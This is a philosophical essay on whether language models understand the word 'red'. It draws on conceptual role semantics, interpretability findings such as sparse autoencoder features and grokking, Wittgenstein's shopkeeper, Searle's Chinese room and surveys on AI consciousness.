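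Recent research seems to challenge the idea that a word's relations to other words fix its meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small program that learns to reproduce a model's hidden states from a long list of components, using only a few at a time. People can often interpret these components, which researchers call features. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, Claude kept talking about the bridge and even said that it was the bridge. If hidden states consist of features, perhaps the meaning of "king" is a combination of "royal", "masculine" and "leader", and its relations to other words follow from that combination.

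"Red" is a traditional problem for theories that divide a word's meaning into parts. Being coloured seems to be part of what "red" means, so the rest of its meaning should be whatever distinguishes red from other colours. But, as Fodor pointed out, anything that has this remaining part must already be a colour, so the "coloured" part adds nothing and we have not divided the meaning. Grindrod doesn't try to solve this puzzle. He thinks it is worse for features because they come in degrees, and it is hard to say what half of "royal" would mean.

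Grindrod's main reply is that features don't look like the basic parts of meanings. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, the strongest feature responded to forms of the word "grow". Others he sampled responded to roofing materials or aviation regulations. Larger autoencoders also often have more specific features, not more basic ones. A small one might learn separate features for "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", while a larger one might learn features such as "red circle" and "red square", because it can then describe a red square with one feature instead of two. He concludes that features are more like extra words, with their own neighbours in the same network.

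This seems a fair reading of the evidence so far, though the evidence shows only that current autoencoders haven't found basic parts of meaning. Newer ones encourage a hierarchy from general features to specific ones, and Grindrod accepts that these might do better. His argument is also about the picture of meaning that language models suggest, and he doesn't claim that the picture must be true of human language because the models work.

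### Are the connections inferences?

A model learns which words tend to follow others, but a conceptual role consists largely of inferences, and the likelier word doesn't always match the better inference. For example, reporting bias may make "green" more likely than "yellow" before "banana", even though the better inference from "This is a banana" is that it is yellow. Millière and Buckner consider it unclear whether the correlations a model learns amount to inferential roles or only simulate them.

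In principle, probabilities can describe inferences. In 1977, the philosopher Hartry Field proposed that two sentences A and B have the same conceptual role if and only if

P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every other sentence C

Here P(A | C) is how strongly someone would believe A given C, whereas a language model's probabilities are for which token comes next. A model could give "The moon is made of red cheese" a high probability in a children's story without having anything like a belief that it is true. To use such a definition for models, we would have to find probabilities that track what the model treats as true, perhaps in its answers to questions.

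Block rejected Field's definition partly because he wanted roles to be causes, and his own version is easier to test. In his example, a system contains the sentence "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". The arrow means "if ... then" provided that adding "Felix is a cat" tends to make the system write "Felix is an animal", and adding "Felix is not an animal" tends to make it write "Felix is not a cat". We could test "red" in a similar way. If a story mentions a red cup, we could change the cup's colour to blue in the model's hidden states and ask the model whether the cup matches the tomatoes or the sky. The altered state would be playing a part in an inference if the answer changed to the sky, but not if the model only wrote "blue" instead of "red" and still matched the cup with the tomatoes.

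Even a model that passed might lack what Millière and Buckner call normative force, since inferences can be right or wrong, while events just follow one another. But the same problem arises for people, because a person's answers, like those of Wittgenstein's pupil, don't settle which rule they meant to follow, and so don't settle which answers are mistakes. Block notes that every theory that explains truth and reference by natural facts faces some form of this problem. It is therefore a weak reason to deny conceptual roles to models in particular.

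### Perception and action at the edges

The most serious objection comes from Block's own definition. He wrote in 1986 that a conceptual role links sensory inputs to behavioural outputs. The inputs for "red" include seeing a red light as well as reading about one, and the outputs include braking as well as writing "stop". Millière and Buckner point out that language models don't straightforwardly have senses or behaviour. A text-only model takes in and produces only text, so it seems to have the part of the role that relates words to each other, but not the links to perception and action.

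Defenders can say that a role with missing connections is still a role. Piantadosi and Hill compare the situation to learning that water is H₂O, which enriched a concept that already had meaning. They suggest that adding senses to a model would do the same for meanings it already has, and they agree that perception and action like ours might produce the richest understanding. Their comparison works less well for "red". People could recognise water by sight and drink it before they knew any chemistry, but a text-only model lacks the part of the word's role that most people learn first.

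Another answer is Block's, which divides meaning into two factors. One is a word's role inside the head, and the other is the connection between words and the world. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" share the second factor, because they are about the same man, but differ in the first, because Lois Lane would believe only one of them. A model could then get part of the internal role of "red" from its training and inherit the word's reference from the people who wrote its corpus. Gilbert Harman's version has only one factor, a role that includes the tomatoes themselves. On that version, a text-only model is missing more of the meaning, because it neither perceives tomatoes nor acts on them.

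Fodor argued that conceptual role semantics gives the wrong result for Helen Keller, since her thoughts about water lacked the usual links to sight and sound, but she could still mean what others mean by "Water tastes great". Block answers that a two-factor theorist can say she was talking about the same stuff. The same answer applies to a blind person's use of "red", and would apply to a text-only model's use if the model's words refer. But Keller could taste water, so her case doesn't show that a word can have its meaning without any sensory links.

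Some theorists treat words for sensations as an exception. Block mentions a mixed theory on which these basic words get their meaning directly from experience, and all other words get theirs from their connections to each other and to the basic words. The colour sense of "red" is an obvious candidate for a basic word. A text-only model might then understand "in the red" much better than "a red dress", because debt involves promises, payments and accounts. But the theory would imply that people born blind miss most of the meaning of "red", which is hard to reconcile with how well they reason about colour.

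## What understanding a word requires

People can agree about everything a model does with "red" and still disagree about whether it understands the word, because they have different ideas of what understanding requires. Most of the debate draws on five of these ideas.

| Account | Someone understands "red" if they... |
|---|---|
| Correct use | use the word as competent speakers do, reliably and in new situations |
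| Inference | draw the right conclusions with it, such as that a red car is coloured and isn't green all over |
| Mechanism | do this through internal states that connect the many ways in which red things appear and people describe them |
| Practice | take part in activities in which people act on the word and correct each other's use of it |
| Consciousness | have conscious experience, or thoughts that are about red things without borrowing their meaning from anyone else |

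Many people combine several of these accounts. For example, someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness will usually expect correct use as well. But a model could satisfy some of the accounts and not others, so they are worth considering separately.

### Answering whatever anyone says

In 1637, René Descartes wrote that a machine might be built to utter words but could never arrange them to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest people can. Language models can now answer in this way, and Millière and Buckner report that they reliably pass short, controlled Turing Tests. If understanding a word means using it correctly, the leading models of late 2026 understand "red", at least in its common uses.

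Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defended a bold version of this view in 2025. They argue that people ordinarily say ChatGPT answered their question, and that people are good at recognising answers. Answering a question requires beliefs and intentions, they say, so a model that answers must have them. An obvious objection is that people also felt understood by ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. Cappelen and Dever reply that this impression soon wears off with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a modern model. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) object in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that a better performance could just produce a stronger illusion. They are right that a lasting impression isn't proof, which is why many people want to know what produces the answers.

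Adding inference to the behavioural test doesn't make it much harder. A current model will conclude that a car that is red all over isn't green, or that a scarlet coat would satisfy someone who asked for a red one. The dispute is about whether a model that produces the right conclusion understands it. The computational linguist Christopher Manning argued in 2022 that understanding a meaning consists in understanding a network of connections among words. If someone tells you that a shehnai is like a traditional Indian oboe, you learn part of what "shehnai" means without having seen or heard one. Manning concluded that language models undoubtedly learn meanings too.

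In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt objects that this explanation helps you only because you already understand "oboe" and "Indian". He distinguishes co-text, the words around a word, from context, which also includes the situation, other people's behaviour and the world the speakers live in. A baby understands some context before it knows any words, and uses that understanding to learn them. A model has only co-text. Durt accepts that co-text makes up for the missing context remarkably well, because its patterns come from people who used words in context.

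Durt is right about how people learn "shehnai", but it doesn't follow that every learner must start from words it already understands. To support that broader claim, he imagines a person who has only the relations among meaningless tokens, and compares this person with the one in John Searle's Chinese room. His case against Manning therefore depends on how good Searle's argument is.

### Three tiers of machine understanding

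If the same answers could come from understanding or from something shallower, it makes sense to look at how a model produces them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) draws on Wittgenstein's remark about a kind of understanding that consists in "seeing connections". The paper distinguishes three tiers of this understanding and looks for evidence of each inside models.

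The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different appearances and descriptions of the same thing. The main example is Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responds to descriptions of the bridge in many languages and to photographs of it. To rule out a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general, the Anthropic researchers who found it checked that it responded most strongly only when the text or picture was about this bridge. Strengthening the feature made Claude keep talking about the bridge, which shows that the feature affects what the model says.

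A feature for red would have to pass the same tests. It should respond to "scarlet", "rojo" and a picture of a tomato, but less to colours in general, and changing it should change the model's output about colour. Beckmann and Queloz expect training to produce such features wherever a distinction helps prediction, but they acknowledge that sparse autoencoders sometimes pick up statistical artefacts instead.

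The middle tier is state-of-the-world understanding, in which a model connects these features to form facts. Much of this happens in the network that processes each position separately after attention. In a simplified example, the network receives the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and adds

0.9 × "in San Francisco" + 1.0 × "completed in 1937" + 0.8 × "designed by Joseph Strauss"

to the hidden state, where later layers can use it. In the same way, a direction for ripe tomatoes could add one for red. Experiments that alter models' internal states confirm that these networks do most of the work of recalling facts.

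Some facts change, as when someone repaints a cup, so a model must also keep track of changes. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of Othello-GPT, which updates its internal record of the board after every move and uses it to predict the next move.

### Adding on a circle

The highest tier is principled understanding, in which a model replaces a collection of facts with the rule behind them. The best evidence comes from arithmetic. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. The model soon got every training example right by memorising them, but it did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on new ones rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking".

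The researchers found that the model had learned to treat numbers as angles. It placed each number on a circle and added two numbers by combining their rotations, so that sums over 113 wrapped round automatically. To add a and b, it gave each possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), summed over five values of k

where k is how many times faster than the basic circle a circle turns. The cosine is 1 for the right answer, whatever k is. With k = 1, the wrong answers 12 and 14 also score 0.998, which is too close to be safe. With k = 40, they score only −0.61, but some other wrong answers score nearly 1. Adding several circles together leaves the right answer clearly ahead.

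The model didn't stop memorising as soon as it had learned the rule. Training also penalised large weights, and accuracy jumped once this penalty had removed most of the memorised answers. Without the penalty, accuracy didn't jump. Training on prediction can therefore produce a rule, but it needs some pressure towards simplicity.

The equivalent for "red" would be a model that computes how similar two colours are from their positions on a hue loop, rather than from a stored fact about each pair. Nobody has yet shown this in a text-only model.

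### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz warn that large models seldom rely on a single mechanism. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the sum at about 92, others work out its final digits, and together they give 95. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it combines a pathway that makes all sports more likely with another that favours basketball and suppresses the alternatives. A model completing "The ripe tomato is" might likewise combine a mechanism that makes colour words more likely with another that favours "red" in particular.

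The mechanisms can also conflict. Researchers have found a circuit in a language model that correctly follows the form of a logical argument but is outweighed by circuits that respond to its content. The model was less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument about edible fruit. People are similarly more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion.

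Philosophers of science have often held that the deepest understanding explains many facts with few principles, and some critics therefore deny that this patchwork counts as understanding. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people need simple principles because they can't keep a thousand rules of thumb in mind, whereas a model can store that many. They don't think every kind of understanding requires simplicity.

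Principles also cover cases unlike any the learner has met, an advantage their reply leaves out. The circle method gives the right answer for pairs of numbers that weren't in the training examples, whereas a rule of thumb may fail when circumstances change. If a model's patchwork fails in unfamiliar cases, that is a good reason to say the model understands less. But this argument is weaker for "red" than for arithmetic. No single principle explains why people call foxes, cheap wine and unprofitable theatres red, so a human speaker's knowledge of the word must be partly a patchwork too.

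### Five red apples

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* opens with an example of words in use. Someone hands a shopkeeper a slip that reads "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens a drawer marked "apples", then looks up "red" on a chart and finds a colour sample next to it. He counts aloud to five, taking an apple that matches the sample at each number. Wittgenstein imagines someone asking how the shopkeeper knows where to look up "red" and what to do with "five". He answers that the shopkeeper simply acts as described, and that explanations come to an end somewhere.

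The shopkeeper does something different with each word. He matches "apples" to a label and "red" to a sample, and uses "five" to know when to stop. Wittgenstein went on to say that, for a large class of cases, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. Durt points out that Wittgenstein meant far more by "use" than which words appear together, though people sometimes take language models as proof of his claim because the models learn from use alone. Durt, Fuchs and Froese argue in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* (2023) that statistical relations in text reflect only part of meaning because written words are only part of language use.

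How much of the shopkeeper's job a model can do depends on what it is connected to.

| What the shopkeeper does | Text-only model | Model with vision | Model acting through tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the slip as an order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compares an apple with a sample of red | Only if someone supplies the colours as words or numbers | Yes, in photographs | Yes, if it also receives images |
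| Counts out five | In a written list | In a list or a picture | By adding apples to an order |
| Hands over the apples | No | No | By placing the order or controlling a robot |
| Finds out that the customer wanted a darker red | If the customer writes to say so | Also from a picture | Also from a returned order |

A text-only model can handle the word "red" in writing but can't check whether an apple is red. Vision gives a model color samples to compare the apple with. Tools let it use words in ways that have consequences it can observe. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of an agent that deletes a file and then can't open it, which is feedback from the world on its use of "delete". Similarly, an agent could write code to turn a button red, look at a screenshot and see that the button is orange.

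According to the textbook, such feedback usually goes into the model's context and changes its weights only if developers later train it on records of what it did. The textbook also notes that the model doesn't risk getting hurt. It identifies no test of whether acting this way changes how a model represents the words.

### Copying a pattern and following a norm

On the practice account, understanding a word requires more than doing the shopkeeper's job. When the shopkeeper hands over a green apple, he has made a mistake, and he and the customer both treat it as one. Freire and colleagues argue that text-based models learn from the traces of such practices without taking part in them as people do.

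A spelling mistake shows why this might matter. Suppose that one writer in a thousand types "I have red your letter". A base model that matched its corpus perfectly would give "red" a probability of 0.001 at that point, which would be right by the standard of its training. An English speaker would say that "red" is wrong there, even if many people wrote it. If nearly everyone wrote it, dictionaries would eventually accept it, so norms do depend on use in the long run. But a usage can be common and still violate a norm, so its frequency alone doesn't show whether it is correct.

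The reply is that text also contains evidence of norms, such as teachers' corrections, style guides and people mocking each other's spelling. A current model asked to proofread the letter will change "red" to "read" and explain why, and later training lowers the scores of answers that contain mistakes. Children also begin by copying what they hear and gradually learn that some of it is wrong.

However, someone can know a norm without being subject to it. An anthropologist may be able to predict which foods a community forbids and still eat them at home. To follow the norm for "red", a model would have to treat its own misuse of the word as a reason to change what it says. Current models do this within a conversation. If a user tells one that the apples in the photograph are maroon, it will usually withdraw "red" and revise any conclusions it based on that word. But the model may make the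 same mistake with the next user unless the system keeps notes or developers train on the transcript.

It is also unclear who is responsible for a model's mistakes. A shopkeeper who keeps selling the wrong apples loses customers, but when a model makes errors, the company that runs it bears the consequences. We could therefore describe the model as a junior member of the practice or as equipment that its members use. The first description becomes more natural as people more often correct models, argue with them and rely on their output.

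Wittgenstein's remarks don't settle this. *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence* (Penco 2024) describes readers who use him against AI and others who think he is compatible with it. Hubert Dreyfus argued that no one can program a form of life, the shared way of living in which words have their use. Neumayer suggested in 1986 that our dealings with robots might bring them into our form of life. Wittgenstein wrote that we say only of a human being, and of what is like one, that it thinks. He also described thinking as "the activity of operating with signs", which a computer does. One commentator noted that to rule machines out for good, we would have to know that they could never become enough like human beings, which is hard to establish in advance.

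### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle thought that no amount of correct use could be enough for understanding a word. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself in a room with a large book of rules, written in English, that tell him which Chinese characters to hand back in response to which others. He knows no Chinese, but when people outside hand in questions in Chinese, he follows the rules and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. If someone asks what colour ripe tomatoes are, he hands back "红", which means red, but to him it is just a shape.

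Searle later set out the argument in steps:

1. Computer programs work only by manipulating symbols according to their form (syntax).
2. Minds have thoughts with meaning (semantics).
3. Manipulating symbols according to their form is not enough for meaning.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The Chinese room thought experiment supports the third step. Searle does everything the program does and still doesn't understand Chinese, so a computer running the same program wouldn't understand it either.

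According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that includes the rule book and his notes, and the whole system might understand Chinese although he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and "红" would still mean nothing to him.

This answer is less decisive than it looks. If Searle memorised the rules, his brain would be carrying out a process that he couldn't follow from the inside, just as he can't follow how it recognises faces, so we couldn't learn from his own report whether that process involved understanding. Our intuitions are also unreliable here because we have no experience of anything on this scale. A model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions for each token, so a person doing one a second would need about 500 years to produce a single token.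 Still, the systems reply shows only that Searle's story is compatible with the system understanding Chinese, which is not a positive reason to think that it does.

According to the robot reply, the room does lack something, which the program would gain if it were put in a robot with cameras and arms, so that it could look for red apples and pick them up. Searle replied that the camera would just send more symbols into the room, which he would process without knowing that they came from a camera. He added that anyone who makes this reply has given up the original claim by admitting that symbols alone aren't enough for understanding.

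Searle's second point is right, but it doesn't count against models that do have cameras and tools. If his first point worked, it would also rule out understanding in humans, because the eye sends the brain only electrical pulses, and no single nerve cell knows that they came from an apple. Searle thinks brains produce understanding through their particular biological powers, but, as Freire and colleagues note about consciousness, nobody knows how much of the biological detail is necessary.

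Evidence about features and circuits doesn't affect the Chinese room argument. Searle could accept everything that Beckmann and Queloz report and still say that it is all syntax. They disagree about whether any way of organising a program could be enough for understanding, and no experiment on a particular model could settle that.

### Does understanding "red" need experience?

Searle's conclusion is about minds in general, but people who share it are often thinking of one of two narrower requirements. The first is that understanding "red" requires having experienced red. This is hard to accept, given how well people born blind reason about colour. The second is that understanding "red" requires some conscious experience, though not necessarily of red. Blind people meet this requirement, so they are not a counterexample to it.

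Understanding a word isn't itself a conscious experience. We say that a person in a dreamless sleep understands "red" because they could use the word if we woke them. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness can reply that only a being capable of consciousness can have this ability. They then need to explain what consciousness adds to the ability to use the word well for the right reasons.

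If understanding a word requires consciousness, current models probably don't understand words. Millière and Buckner see an emerging consensus that current models are unlikely to be conscious. Some philosophers think only living things can be conscious. Others think an artificial system could be, but that transformers lack features that leading theories require, such as feedback loops and a "global workspace" that shares information throughout the system.

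Another version of the requirement is original intentionality, which is meaning that doesn't depend on anyone else's interpretation. A traveller's thought about a city seems to have it, whereas a red dot on a map stands for the city only because people use it that way. The philosopher Emma Borg argued in 2025 that a model's sentences have meaning through their links to human usage, but that the model lacks the original intentionality that conscious understanding requires. On her view, "Tomatoes are red" has its usual meaning when a model prints it, but the model doesn't understand it. Someone who thinks that training can give a model's internal states the function of tracking colours can disagree, since those states would then be about colour whether or not anybody interpreted them.

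### Statistics or meanings?

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, makes a different argument about models built on what she calls the statistics-of-occurrence strategy, which trains a neural network on huge amounts of unlabelled text. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, she argues that sensitivity to the statistical properties of words explains the models' behaviour better than sensitivity to the words' meanings does. If so, we have no reason to credit the models with understanding.

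Some results fit this explanation. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, GPT-4 could decode a simple cipher 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Someone who understood the cipher should do about equally well on both. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and models that reason before answering do much better, although the likelihood of the answer still affects them. Likelihood also affects people, who overlook misprints in predictable sentences.

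One answer to Titus is that the two explanations may not compete. To assume that they must is to commit the redescription fallacy, which treats a true low-level description as the whole story. Tracking statistics could be how a model tracks meanings, especially if, as Durt and colleagues hold, much of meaning is embedded in patterns of use. (They don't draw this conclusion themselves, and deny that the models understand.)

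The two explanations also predict different things in some cases. A model that followed the counts in books should give green as the color of most bananas, but the answers of larger text-only models moved away from those counts and towards people's judgments. Titus could respond that the models had picked up subtler statistics from longer passages. But if every success counts as sensitivity to some statistic, however complicated, the statistical explanation no longer predicts anything that the other one doesn't.

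Interventions make for a fairer comparison. When researchers swapped the internal labels that tie people to countries, a model named the capital of the wrong person's country, as they had predicted. Word frequencies alone would not have predicted this, because the text hadn't changed. Explaining the error requires saying what the model's states stood for, so "it's just statistics" is an incomplete explanation. But a state can stand for something in a text without the model having everything Titus would require for understanding.

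### Facts about models and the word "understanding"

In 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a survey asked language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that about half agreed. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because it concerned what might be possible and most respondents had never used a model like today's. The question's wording also makes the result hard to interpret, because two researchers who expected the same things of future models could have given opposite answers if they disagreed about which senses of "understand" were trivial.

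Other surveys have asked about consciousness, which matters here only if understanding requires it. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 3% believed or leaned toward believing that the AI systems of the time were conscious, while 82% believed or leaned toward believing that they were not. In a more recent survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024 was 1%, rising to 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. By contrast, Millière and Buckner mention a survey in which 67% of American adults attributed at least some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT.

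The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested checking whether a dispute is about words by dropping the disputed word and seeing what disagreement remains. Suppose Ana says a model understands "red" and Ben says it doesn't. Without the word "understands", they might find that Ana expects the model to call a rusty gate red when most people would, and Ben expects it to fail. They could test this. They could also disagree about whether a hue loop guides the model's answers, or whether its rules of thumb fail in strange cases. These are also questions about the model, although researchers haven't yet answered them for colour words.

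Ana and Ben might instead agree about all of this and differ only because Ben reserves "understands" for conscious beings. Whether the model is conscious would still be a question of fact, though there is no agreed way to answer it. If the model used "red" competently without being conscious, whether to say it understood the word would largely be a choice about how to use "understands". The disagreement about practice is partly factual, since Ana and Ben can check whether the model accepts and remembers corrections. But whether this makes it a participant depends partly on how people decide to treat it.

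Whether we say a model "understands" still matters, because people use the word to decide whom to trust and whom to blame. Someone who asks a model to sort red wires from brown ones needs to know how often it will be right, including in poor light. Whether the model experiences red doesn't change how often it is right, but it might affect what we owe the model. In a 2023 review of the debate, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer suggested that there may be no single answer to whether models understand, and that people may need to distinguish several kinds of understanding.
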